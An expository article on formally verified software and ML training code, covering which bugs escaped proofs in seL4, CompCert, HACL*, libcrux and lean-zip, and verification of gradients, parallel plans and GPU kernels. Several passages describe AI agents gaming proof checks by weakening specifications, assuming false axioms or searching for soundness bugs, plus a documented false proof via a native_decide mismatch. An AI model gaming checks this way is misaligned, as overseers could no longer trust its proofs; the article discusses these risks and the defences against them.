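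The seL4 team had no correct abstract specification to look up, so it wrote one of 4,900 lines and kept revising it while trying to prove that the design met it. In contrast, a mathematician who finds a gap in the proof of an established theorem normally repairs the proof and keeps the theorem. For example, Axiom Math's agents found errors in the published arguments for the classification, but most were minor and the theorem still held.

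When a proof about software fails, the statement being proved may be false, and then either the program or the specification has to change. In one case from seL4, the kernel misread the interrupt controller's signal for "no interrupt", so the team corrected the code. In another, the code limited the size of the numbers that identify address spaces, which was legitimate but missing from the specification, so the team added the limit there. A proof assistant would accept either kind of repair in either case, so only someone who knows what the kernel is for can choose the right one.

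This matters more when an AI agent does the work. An agent told only to make the proof succeed can weaken the specification until the program meets it. So a person has to review every change to the specification, and a 4,900-line specification is much harder to review than one sentence about whole numbers.

Unlike proofs of famous theorems, software proofs rarely need a deep new idea. Most of the work on seL4 went into finding facts that every operation preserves and checking hundreds of routine cases. An AI agent can propose such a fact, see which operations violate it, and try again. Klein and colleagues cite Fermat's Last Theorem as a warning that a simple statement can take centuries to prove, and they hope to predict proof effort only for programs whose specifications aren't mathematically complex. Many ordinary programs meet that condition.

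### AI on software proofs

The success rates that Ahman and colleagues report for software proofs come from models older than the agents that proved Fermat's theorem. A team led by Saikat Chakraborty collected 940,000 lines of F*, mostly from Everest, and asked language models to write a missing definition or proof from its formal specification. The best model succeeded at these rates:

| Task | Success rate |
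|---|---|
| Proving a lemma (a helper theorem) | 35% |
| Writing code with a detailed type, which may specify exactly what the code must do | 41% |
| Writing code with a simple type | 61% |

Current models would almost certainly do better, but the differences between the rows are still informative. A simple type might specify only that a function takes a list of numbers and returns one, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass. A detailed type could rule that function out by requiring the same numbers in ascending order. Part of the higher success rate for simple types may come from weaker specifications, and a success rate means little without knowing what the specifications required.

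These rates are also for single definitions. If a program needed ten lemmas and a model had an independent 35% chance of proving each, it would prove all ten about once in 36,000 attempts. But a tool that proves a third of the lemmas is already useful to someone who can prove the rest. Ahman and colleagues write that some of them use AI assistants every day to complete and reorganise F* code, and that chatbots help newcomers get started.

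AI can also help with finding the specification, which the Everest team had to do for Hyper-V's network code by reading and testing the old parsers. In 3DGen, AI agents read a document describing a message format and write a specification in 3D, the language that EverParse turns into verified C. A tool then generates test messages from the specification, the user says which should be valid, and the agents revise the specification until it matches the user's answers. People still decide what the parser should accept, but judging examples takes less expertise than writing formal definitions. Another system, Clover, has an AI model translate a formal specification back into ordinary language so that it can be compared with the original request. This comparison depends on the translation being accurate, which no proof guarantees.

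AI may help with maintenance sooner than with new projects. When the HACL* team spent nearly a year catching up with F*, neither the cryptographic standards nor what the code was supposed to compute had changed. The team had to restore proofs of statements it already knew to be right, which is the same kind of task as formalising a known theorem. Repairing an unstable solver proof is similar, because renaming a variable can break the proof but leaves the statement true. AI would help less with a change like seL4's reply capabilities, where the team first had to work out which of the kernel's old guarantees should still hold.

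## Which bugs got past the proofs?

seL4, CompCert and HACL* have all had bugs since their teams finished the first proofs. The Csmith tests of CompCert showed the most common pattern, in which the error lies in code that nobody has proved. Errors have also turned up in specifications, in the translation from proved source to running program, and in the proof tools. Some attacks exploit effects, such as timing, that the proofs don't model at all.

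### Unproved code next to proved code

HACL* comes with about 1,800 lines of C stubs, unproved routines that connect its 135,000 lines of verified code to each platform. The stubs are about 1.3% of the total, yet Bhargavan writes that bugs there were more common than errors in the specifications. Some concerned endianness, the order in which a processor stores the bytes of a number. Some processors store 258 as the bytes 1 and 2 (1 × 256 + 2), and others store it as 2 and 1. A stub that assumes the wrong order reads 258 as 513, and the verified code then calculates correctly with the wrong number. Users found these bugs on platforms that HACL*'s automatic tests didn't cover.

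Version 13.0.0 of seL4 fixed two bugs in unverified parts of the kernel. One affected 64-bit Arm processors since version 5.0.0. A program could ask the kernel to discard cached data for a page of memory that the program was only allowed to read. The hardware doesn't permit this, but the kernel didn't check, so the system halted. The other bug affected multicore Arm machines with virtual machine support, in versions 12.0.0 and 12.1.0. If a program sent an interrupt to a virtual processor that wasn't attached to any thread, the kernel followed a null pointer to memory address 0.

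Indan Zupancic worked through the consequences of the multicore bug on seL4's mailing list in November 2024. On most systems the kernel has no memory at address 0, so it halts. On a system that does, the kernel might mistake the contents of that memory for a processor core's number, write the value 1 past the end of a kernel array, and then hang. Zupancic thought it very unlikely that an attacker could take over the machine this way, because the attacker would have to control the memory near address 0 and could write only a single 1. The user who had raised the question was less confident, and described spending months on a flaw from 2007 that was "almost impossible to exploit" before finding a way. Zupancic also pointed out that verification would have caught the bug if it had covered the multicore configuration.

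In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in three systems that coordinate several computers, including IronFleet, some of whose developers later helped start Everest. They reviewed and tested the systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the code connecting the proved program to the network and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. They found none in the proved protocols.

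AI agents now write verified programs too, and other agents attack them. Ten agents wrote and proved lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib in the language of the proof assistant Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. (On its own this is a weak specification, since two functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it.)

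kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend of fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see what breaks. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the attacking agent, a Claude model, wouldn't know that the code was verified and give up early. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and made 105 million runs. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but the agent did find two bugs elsewhere.

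One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, for which the agents had written no theorems. A 156-byte file that falsely listed several exabytes of data could make the program try to reserve that much memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, using the extra 24 for its own records. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then reads data into the 23-byte space as if it were enormous, and overwrites the memory beyond it. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and proofs about a program did not protect it from the bug.

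Fuzzing of this kind mainly detects crashes and memory errors, so it is weaker evidence that lean-zip's output is always right.

### Wrong specifications

Bhargavan reports that the HACL* team twice found bugs in its high-level specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. Testing a specification and checking it by eye against the standard make such errors less likely but evidently don't eliminate them. These bugs are more troubling than one in a stub, because the proofs worked as intended and the proved code was still wrong.

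A specification also includes the model of the machine. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) analyses where an error could make CompCert generate wrong code. In one known case, CompCert's description of assembly code misstated which registers an operation uses. The compiler relies on this description to decide where to keep values. If the description omits a register that the operation overwrites, the compiler may leave a value there that the program needs later. The proof can't reveal the problem, because it uses the same wrong description.

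Users can also be mistaken about what a specification guarantees. seL4's reference manual describes in English what each call does, and most programmers rely on it. But Sison explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody had proved that the abstract specification agrees with the manual. The gap came up when researchers verifying Microkit, a library for building systems on seL4, had to assume that the kernel's calls behave as the manual describes.

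The gap is hard to close for calls that wait, such as `Recv`, which a program can use to wait for a signal from another program. Before the signal arrives, the kernel may handle any number of unrelated calls and interrupts. seL4's proofs deal with one entry into the kernel at a time, so the team has to prove that none of these events disturbs anything the waiting program relies on. Sison knows of no earlier kernel project that proved this for a call that waits on another program. As of 2026 the proofs were almost complete for a few cases. Sison doesn't report any bug from this gap, but a program that relied on the manual would be depending on something unproved.

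### Errors in translation

Ahman and colleagues count six bugs in KaRaMeL, the unverified translator that turns HACL*'s F* code into C. One involved the expression (255 + 1) / 2 in 8-bit arithmetic. In the source language, 8-bit numbers run from 0 to 255, so 255 + 1 wraps around to 0, and half of that is 0. But C converts small numbers to a larger type before adding them, so it gets 256, and half of that is 128. A programmer could prove that the result is 0 and then get 128 from the translated program. The translation looks faithful because both expressions have the same symbols in the same order.

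A bug of this kind in a CompCert routine for copying blocks of memory silently produced wrong code for four processor architectures. Programs copy memory constantly, so it was potentially much more serious than a bug in an obscure case of arithmetic.

Monniaux and Boulmé also analyse how CompCert becomes a runnable program. Its developers wrote most of it in Coq. A tool called the extractor translates that code into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and the result is combined with handwritten OCaml code. Coq treats every function as always returning the same result for the same input, but an OCaml function can keep a hidden counter and return 1, then 2, then 3. Suppose a Coq program calls such a function twice with the same input and checks that the results are equal. One can prove in Coq that the check succeeds, but it fails when the program runs.

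CompCert calls several handwritten OCaml functions in this way, including its register allocator, which has a few variables that keep their values between calls. The verified checker rejects bad allocations, which limits the danger. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no bug in the extractor that could make CompCert miscompile a program, but they note that CompCert may be the only major project that uses the extractor, which would mean that few other people test it.

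Proving the machine code directly avoids these translators, as the seL4 team did when it checked gcc's output. In November 2026, Google DeepMind did this for libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the unmodified compiled code. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. That is about five times as long as seL4's original abstract specification, so people still have a lot to review. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* says the project found no new flaws in the parts it covered, which don't include group chats or key generation.

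### False proofs that a tool accepts

A soundness bug lets a verification tool accept a false statement as proved. Ahman and colleagues count 26 of them in F*. Monniaux and Boulmé quote an estimate of one critical bug a year in Coq, even though Coq, unlike F*, has a small core that checks every proof.

Few of these bugs threaten real proofs. For example, one of Coq's fast evaluators mishandled data types with more than 255 alternatives, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so in principle someone could have used the bug to prove any compiler correct. But for such a bug to do harm in CompCert, a developer would have to trigger it by accident, in code that looked innocent. It would also have to hide a real mistake in an optimisation, and that mistake would have to be rare enough to escape testing. Monniaux and Boulmé consider this highly unlikely,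 and the same reasoning applies to most of F*'s bugs.

The argument depends on nobody looking for a way to get a false proof accepted. An AI agent that tries thousands of variations until the tool accepts one is, in effect, looking for such a way, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. According to 0dev's *AI-Assisted Collatz Conjecture Disproof Fails, Exposing Critical Lean 4 Kernel Bug*, this happened when somebody used AI to try to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The attempt failed but exposed a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, which the developers fixed in version 4.32.2.

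In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits found another way to prove a false statement in Lean while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a string. If a program asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition of the function returned an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Trail of Bits used this mismatch to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction in a few lines.

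The trick depends on `native_decide`, an option that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which makes the compiler part of the trusted computing base. Lean lists this assumption when a user asks what a theorem depends on. The core that checks Lean proofs was not at fault this time, and proofs that avoid the option are unaffected. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory error about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch itself within five days.

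### Timing

seL4's confidentiality theorem rules out leaks through memory but not through time. Suppose that a hostile program, T, has access to a secret and wants to pass it to an accomplice, S, although the kernel gives them no way to communicate. Both use the processor's caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. To send a 1, T reads enough of its own memory to push S's data out of the cache, and to send a 0 it does nothing. When S runs next, it times its own reads, and if they are slow, it has received a 1. Neither program has touched the other's memory, so none of this violates the theorem.

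The seL4 group calls its answer time protection. The kernel must either give each program its own part of every such hardware component or return the component to a fixed state before switching programs. Clearing a cache takes longer when the cache holds more changed data, so the kernel must also delay the next program until a fixed time. Otherwise S could measure how long the clearing took.

Earlier measurements by the group showed that this works in practice, as far as the hardware allows. The kernel can divide the large caches by giving programs carefully chosen regions of memory, but it can't divide the small ones inside each core. The x86 and Arm chips that the group tested had no instructions to clear some of those components, and the x86 chips could clear the innermost cache only by clearing every other level too, which takes too long. The group also tried to clear caches by filling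 them with other data, but couldn't feasibly verify this method without knowing the rules that determine what each cache discards.

The group and ETH Zürich now have an experimental RISC-V platform with the missing features, including an instruction that clears everything in the core and then waits until a set time. Sison reports that the proofs for seL4 are still in progress. They will apply only to hardware with these features, so they won't cover the chips in most of today's computers.

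A compiler can put back the secret-dependent branches that HACL*'s programmers avoided, so the running time of the cryptographic code can depend on its secrets. The program still computes the right answer, so neither the correctness proof nor an ordinary test would reveal the change. Bhargavan acknowledges that the newer library libcrux has the same problem, and that its developers rely on careful coding rather than a guarantee about the compiled program.

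Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptographic library that language models wrote entirely in assembly, for six kinds of processor. Its developers report Lean proofs that every algorithm is correct and that its running time doesn't depend on secrets. Because the code doesn't go through a compiler, a compiler can't break either property, but the proofs still depend on an accurate description of each processor. The proofs about libsignal also cover machine code, but not leaks through timing and other side channels.

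### The dispute over libcrux

In 2026 a dispute over libcrux raised the question of when a library can be called verified. libcrux comes from Cryspen, a Paris company that Bhargavan co-founded. Its main critic, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, calls the company CE Labs in his papers and in the posts of his firm, Symbolic Software. The library combines HACL* code, newer Rust code that the company verifies by translating it into F* with Hax, and unverified code around both. The newer code implements ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures, both meant to withstand quantum computers.

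In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same input on two kinds of Arm computer. Some Arm chips have an instruction that speeds up the hash function SHA-3. On chips without it, libcrux used an unverified substitute that passed the wrong arguments. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) says this caused corrupted hashes, wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. Bhargavan, whose newer test machines never ran the faulty code, later took responsibility for the bug.

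On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* accused the company of burying this incident, because a third party had filed the only public advisory. It also described new bugs, of widely varying severity, in libcrux and in hpke-rs, a related library for encrypting messages. hpke-rs counted messages with a 32-bit number, which could never reach the limit it was checked against. After about 4.3 billion messages, the count would return to zero and the library would reuse values that must never repeat, which can let an attacker read the messages. Another bug reduced the randomness in a signing key from 256 bits to 251, which the post itself says is still secure against brute force.

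Bhargavan replied on 12 February that verification doesn't remove all bugs, that libcrux was still an early release, and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". In an advisory published the same day and reproduced by GCVE (2026), Cryspen credited Kobeissi with reporting two of the problems it had fixed.

Kobeissi responded within days. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* described two errors in the ML-KEM specification and a false lemma in a proof.

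One of the specification errors is easy to check. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits and later expands them again. To expand x, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Adding half the divisor before dividing gives the right rounding:

(3329 · x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ, ignoring any remainder

The specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down, and belongs in the formula for compression, where 3,329 is the divisor. With d = 1 and x = 0, the wrong formula gives 832 instead of 0. The post's claim that the two formulas disagree on every input is slightly too strong, since both give 0 when d = 11 and x = 0. The other specification error was a missing step in encryption, so the specification added numbers in two incompatible representations. The false lemma was that certain 12-bit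 numbers always fit in one bit.

In both places where the specification was wrong, the Rust code was right. F* didn't detect the mismatch because the project's build settings made it accept the relevant proofs without checking them. If F* had checked them, they would have failed, because correct code doesn't meet an incorrect specification, and the team would have had to find out why. The post argues that even completed proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition, but nobody could have completed them.

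Bhargavan's statement was therefore defensible in a narrow sense, because none of these findings involved running code that was wrong despite a finished proof. But the project's status table listed the affected modules as proved correct, while the build skipped their proofs by default. Symbolic Software found no automatic process in the repository that turned on the slower proofs. Even a user who read the table carefully would have been misled, and I don't think "no bugs in the verified code" would reassure them much.

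Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) describes two bugs in unverified code for checking ML-DSA signatures. A signature contains a list of numbers that must all be below a limit, which is 130,994 for the smallest version of ML-DSA. In one bug, a stray factor of two raised libcrux's limit to 262,066. The signature format can't hold a number above 131,072, so the check could never fail, and libcrux would accept some signatures that other libraries reject. A programmer introduced the error while reorganising the code, as happened with the flipped sign in OpenAI's 2019 experiment. Cryspen fixed both bugs on 4 March.

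The same post reports an error in the F* description of a processor instruction, where a function meant to multiply x by y instead multiplied x by itself. The post concludes that any proof resting on this description is worthless, but its own account suggests a smaller problem. The definition was hidden from the solver, which was given only a list of unproved statements about the function. Those statements describe ordinary multiplication, so conclusions drawn from them would still hold for the real processor unless a proof also used the hidden definition. The statements contradict the definition, but nobody had noticed because F* accepts such statements without proof.

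Symbolic Software's *CE Labs' Approach to TLS* (7 March 2026) added five bugs in related projects and put the total at sixteen. The June revision of Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026), the paper on the dispute, instead presents thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine, an endianness bug, affected users by causing decryption failures in Signal.

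*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines Hax and presents five programs that compile, pass their tests and translate into F* without a warning, yet contain a security gap. Kobeissi wrote these programs to demonstrate weaknesses in the translation, so their gaps don't count as bugs in released software.

Both sides drew criticism for their conduct. Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then adopted them under the chief executive's name. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* quotes Bhargavan telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". A critic quoted in Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* thought Kobeissi's handling of the affair "never seemed to be in good faith or proportional".

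Independent testing in April 2026 produced better results for libcrux. *Roughly one in twelve* compares five ML-KEM libraries on the same inputs, in about 181 million calls. libcrux's results never differed from the others, although the tests exposed a missing check in Cloudflare's CIRCL library. The comparison covers only ML-KEM, and random inputs would probably miss a very rare error. The results would also have matched if the developers of all five libraries had misread the standard in the same way.

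### How many of the bugs were in proved code?

Four of the collections above give exact counts:

| Collection | Bugs | Unproved code | Specifications and proofs | Tools and runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and colleagues, three distributed systems | 16 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Kobeissi, libcrux and hpke-rs | 13 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| kirancodes.me, lean-zip | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| seL4, fixed in version 13.0.0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
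| Total | 33 | 23 | 7 | 3 |

About 70% of these bugs were in unproved code. None of the 33 cases involved code violating a correct specification that a completed, valid proof had covered. This is unsurprising, because a valid proof rules out such a violation unless something the proof relies on is wrong, in which case the bug belongs in another column. A more useful measure is how often proved code did the wrong thing for any reason. That would include the two specification errors in HACL* and CompCert's misstated register use, which are not in the table.

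The 70% is not a general rate either, because the researchers chose which projects to examine and often went straight to the boundary, where they expected to find bugs. The share also depends on how much of each system is unproved, so a project could raise it by adding unverified code. Developers fix some bugs without announcing them, and nobody knows how many remain. A fair comparison would require searching proved and unproved code equally hard and counting errors per line in each. The lean-zip trial comes closest, since it ran the same fuzzers on both kinds of code over the same 19 hours, but it found only two bugs.

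## What can be proved about the code that trains a network?

The code that trains a network is ordinary software, so a team can write a specification for each part of it and try to prove that the code complies. No team appears to have verified a whole pipeline for a large model, but researchers have proved useful things about several of its layers. Each layer needs its own specification:

| Layer | A possible specification |
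|---|---|
| Gradient computation | For every weight, the program computes the true derivative of the loss |
| Optimiser | Each step changes every trainable weight by the stated formula and changes nothing else |
| Splitting over many machines | The machines together compute what one enormous machine would |
| GPU kernels | Each kernel computes its mathematical operation, whatever order its threads run in |
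| Compiler | The compiled program gives the same results as the original on every input |
| Arithmetic | The result is within a stated distance of the exact one |
| Hardware | Every instruction does what the chip's manual says |

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of where the mistakes are, based on 88 silent training errors with known causes. Users' own code caused 32% of them, and frameworks such as PyTorch, the library many researchers use to build networks, caused another 32%. Mathematical operations and hardware caused 12% each, and compilers 8%. Seventy of the cases came from public GitHub reports and only two from industrial reports, so the mix of causes inside a large laboratory may be quite different.

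### Gradients and optimisers

A gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Programs compute it by backpropagation, which starts at the loss and works back through the calculation, multiplying the derivatives of the steps. If the calculation uses a value twice, the program has to add the two contributions. For w · w, each factor contributes w, so the derivative is 2w. A program that overwrites one contribution with the other returns only w. Training would still reduce the loss, but more slowly, so the mistake could easily go unnoticed.

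Certigrad, which Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) describe in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, was the first machine-learning system developed with machine-checked proofs. They introduce their method with the function log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer thinks its derivative is 1 / (1 + eˣ) and tries to prove it in Lean. Lean simplifies the claim to

1 / (1 + eˣ) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

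This is false for every x except 0, so the proof fails. But the right-hand side is the correct derivative, so the programmer can copy it into the code.

Certigrad handles networks that make random choices, so the gradient it computes varies from run to run. The main theorem is that the average of these gradients equals the gradient of the average loss. The proof exposed two errors in a short piece of code that saves intermediate results for reuse. It also exposed gaps in the specification, which, for example, had not required every node in the calculation to have a different name.

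The proof added no running time, because Lean checks it only once, during development. When Selsam and colleagues trained a small model on images of handwritten digits, Certigrad took 7% longer per pass through the data than Google's framework TensorFlow. However, training spends most of its time multiplying matrices, and Certigrad left that to Eigen, a fast, unverified library.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar theorem for a system that looks much more like PyTorch. If the derivative of every operation in a network has been proved correct, backpropagation returns the exact derivative of the whole network. Some common operations have no derivative at certain points, such as max(0, x) at x = 0, and the theorem needs extra conditions there. TorchLean also makes the size of each array part of its type, so Lean rejects a program that combines arrays of incompatible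 sizes. TorchLean runs small examples of language, image and reinforcement-learning models, but the fast GPU code it can call has not been proved correct.

The simplest optimiser multiplies the gradient by a small step size and subtracts the result from the weights. TorchLean includes this optimiser and more elaborate ones as Lean programs, but its theorem covers only the gradient. The formulas are short, and some of the worst mistakes come from applying them to the wrong weights. Jiang and colleagues diagnosed one case in which a user had created the optimiser before preparing the model to run on several GPUs. The optimiser wasn't connected to the weights the model was using, so the model didn't learn.

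A subtler optimiser bug affected BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion weights that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 GPUs over three and a half months. Groups of GPUs held copies of certain small layers that were supposed to stay identical. The optimiser scaled down gradients that were too large, but for these layers it did so only on the first GPU in each group. If a weight is 1, its gradient is 4, the step size is 0.1, and the scaling halves the gradient, the first copy becomes 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 and the others become 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. The copies drifted apart for 10 days while the loss looked normal, and the developers found the bug only because they were investigating another problem.

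### Splitting the work over many machines

Some bugs leave all the copies identical but wrong. Suppose one machine holds three training examples, each with gradient 1, and another holds a single example with gradient 5. The mean over the four examples is (1 + 1 + 1 + 5) / 4 = 2. If each machine averages its own examples and the program then averages the two results, it gets (1 + 5) / 2 = 3. Both machines receive this same wrong value, so their copies still match.

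An equivalence proof replaces the numbers with symbols. Let the first machine's gradients be a, b and c, and the second machine's d. The proof would have to show that

(a + b + c + d) / 4 = ((a + b + c) / 3 + d) / 2

for all values. This holds only when d equals the mean of a, b and c, so an SMT solver would quickly find a counterexample such as 1, 1, 1 and 5. A test could easily miss the bug, because the faulty program gives the right answer whenever the machines hold equally many examples. The correct program adds the machines' sums and divides by the total number of examples.

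Frameworks have many bugs of this general kind. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports between 25 and 28 parallelisation bugs in each of three frameworks, found by reading the frameworks' records. The tool it presents checks the execution plan, which lists every calculation and message in one round of training, and uses the single-machine version of the model as the specification. For every input, each array in the single-machine version must equal the result of combining its pieces from the distributed version by copying, adding or joining them end to end.

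A direct proof about billions of weights would be infeasible, so TrainVerify reduces the problem in two ways. It cuts the calculation into stages at points where the correspondence between pieces and arrays is known, and the solver Z3 checks each stage separately. It also shrinks the arrays. In a matrix multiplication, the same formula gives every entry of the result, so a matrix with thousands of rows can be reduced to a few. Lu and colleagues prove that, for operations with this regularity, equality at the small size implies equality at full size.

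They checked plans for six models on one 32-core server with 1.34 terabytes of memory:

| Model | Weights | GPUs in the plan | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3 | 405 billion | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 billion | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 236 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

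Nine hours on one server is little computation compared with a training run that occupies thousands of GPUs for weeks. Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs in plans for the smallest Llama model, and TrainVerify caught each of them within a minute. It also found three new kinds of faulty plan in nnScaler, the framework it is built on. In one, nnScaler divided a text between machines without dividing the list of word positions, so each machine treated its piece as the start of a new text. The other two had not yet caused wrong results.

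TrainVerify resembles the seL4 team's check of gcc because every new plan needs its own check and the checker has not been proved correct. The theorem also doesn't rule out errors in the single-machine version. If that version had the flipped sign from OpenAI's 2019 experiment, a faithful distributed plan would have it too, and TrainVerify would accept the plan. nnScaler generates both versions that TrainVerify compares, so an error it makes in both could also pass.

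Engineers sometimes approximate a computation on purpose. DeepSeek-V3, for example, sends each piece of text to only some of its specialised subnetworks, and a distributed version may restrict the choice further to reduce communication. TrainVerify can handle this by replacing the approximate step with the exact one before it checks the plan. The theorem then doesn't cover the step that actually runs, so somebody has to judge whether the approximation is acceptable.

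TrainVerify also needs a graph of the calculation, which nnScaler provides, so it can't be applied directly to Megatron-LM, a widely used library in which engineers write the parallel code by hand. Other tools compare graphs by rewriting them with algebraic rules, such as a(b + c) = ab + ac, until they match. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) applies this idea to versions of the same model written in different frameworks, and finds new rules during the comparison.

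### GPU kernels and compilers

TrainVerify assumes that each operation in the plan is implemented correctly. On a GPU, kernels carry out these operations. A kernel is a small program that runs in thousands of threads at once (unrelated to an operating-system kernel like seL4). Kernels are hard to get right because threads can interfere with each other. If two threads each add 1 to a total of 7, both may read 7 and write 8, so the total ends at 8 instead of 9. Tests may miss this kind of error, called a race, because it depends on timing.

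AI systems now write many kernels, and in 2026 several groups began to demand proofs from them. *LARK* (2026) proves in Lean that a kernel written by a language model computes the specified function. It proves the absence of races separately for each kernel instead of assuming it. Three assumptions remain:

- The mathematical model of the GPU matches the real one, apart from stated simplifications.
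- The formal specification means what its author intended.
- The program that calls the kernel puts the data where the kernel expects it, in areas of memory that don't overlap.

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026), AI agents both write GPU code and prove it correct. The system translates the new code and the original PyTorch program into Lean, where an SMT solver tries to prove them equivalent. If the solver fails, another agent can finish the proof itself or add helper theorems for the solver. Because the PyTorch program already exists, the agents can't weaken it to make their work easier.

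The agents could still cheat by assuming something false. Selsam and colleagues show how little it takes. If a system assumes that x / x = 1 for every x, including zero, then

0 = 0 · 1 = 0 · (0 / 0) = (0 · 0) / 0 = 0 / 0 = 1

and every other statement follows. Selsam and colleagues knowingly worked with unsound assumptions in their first draft and repaired them later, because they thought a well-meaning developer was extremely unlikely to exploit one by accident. AI agents are more likely to, so the 2026 system accepts a proof only if it depends on nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. This check would also have rejected the short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem by Trail of Bits.

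*SentryWard* (2026) extends verification to kernels in which groups of threads have different jobs, such as fetching data and multiplying it. *Racer* (2026) uses equivalence checks to look for bugs.

Frameworks also compile programs while the programs are running. PyTorch's compiler produces a fast version of a piece of code along with guards, which are conditions under which that version is valid. If a guard fails, PyTorch compiles the code again. Jiang and colleagues describe a bug in which a guard was missing. If a user ran the model once without computing gradients, PyTorch could keep using the version compiled for that case, and the model would stop learning. The specification is similar to CompCert's. Whenever the guards hold, the compiled code must do what the original would. An attempt to prove this would have failed, because the guards held in a situation where the compiled code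 and the original behaved differently.

Researchers have used both established methods on compilers for this kind of code. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) lists a verified compiler for a tensor language, which is used for calculations on large arrays, and MLIR-TV, a tool that checks individual translations in a framework for building deep-learning compilers. These projects cover parts of the path from PyTorch to the chip, so a team that wanted to verify the whole path would still have to connect them.

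### Rounding and repeatable results

Many of these theorems, including those of Certigrad, TrainVerify and LARK, are about real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 binary digits of precision, so above 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) it can represent only even whole numbers. The sum 10¹⁶ + 1 is therefore rounded to 10¹⁶, and the order of operations matters:

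- (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0
- (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1

A proof over the real numbers treats these as the same calculation. TrainVerify would accept a plan that turned one into the other.

Training often uses 16-bit numbers, where the effect appears much sooner. In the common format bfloat16, which has eight binary digits of precision, 256 + 1 gives 256. A program that adds a thousand ones to a running total therefore never gets past 256. If it sums the ones in four groups of 250 and then adds the group totals in pairs, it gets exactly 1,000. Programmers avoid the worst of these errors by keeping totals in a longer format, but a proof over the real numbers would still hold if they forgot to.

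Ignoring rounding also has an advantage. A distributed run and a single-machine run always give slightly different results, so engineers comparing them have to allow some tolerance, and they can miss a bug whose effect falls within it. Lu and colleagues point out that a missing communication step can look like ordinary loss of precision. A proof over the real numbers needs no tolerance, so it separates mistakes in the algorithm from rounding error.

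Proofs can cover rounding too, but the specification then has to require a result within a certain distance of the exact answer, rather than equal to it. George and colleagues treat each operation as an exact calculation followed by rounding, then add up the possible errors. The resulting bounds quickly become loose. Rounding to 32 bits changes a number by at most about 6 parts in 100 million. If a program adds a million positive numbers one at a time, the errors could in theory build up to about 6% of the total, although in practice they mostly cancel out.

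TorchLean also has a model of 32-bit arithmetic that is exact to the last bit. One stage in the design of a small neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with this model and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python, a factor of about 80,000. The model is therefore practical for checking a few calculations but far too slow for training a large network. George and colleagues also have to assume or test that real GPUs agree with it.

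A related specification is determinism, which requires that the same code, data and random seed always give the same bits. GPU programs often violate it because their threads finish in a different order each time, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. Libraries may also choose between several versions of an operation. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* fixes the order of additions in the compiler. According to its survey, no earlier method can decide whether two compiled GPU kernels return identical bits.

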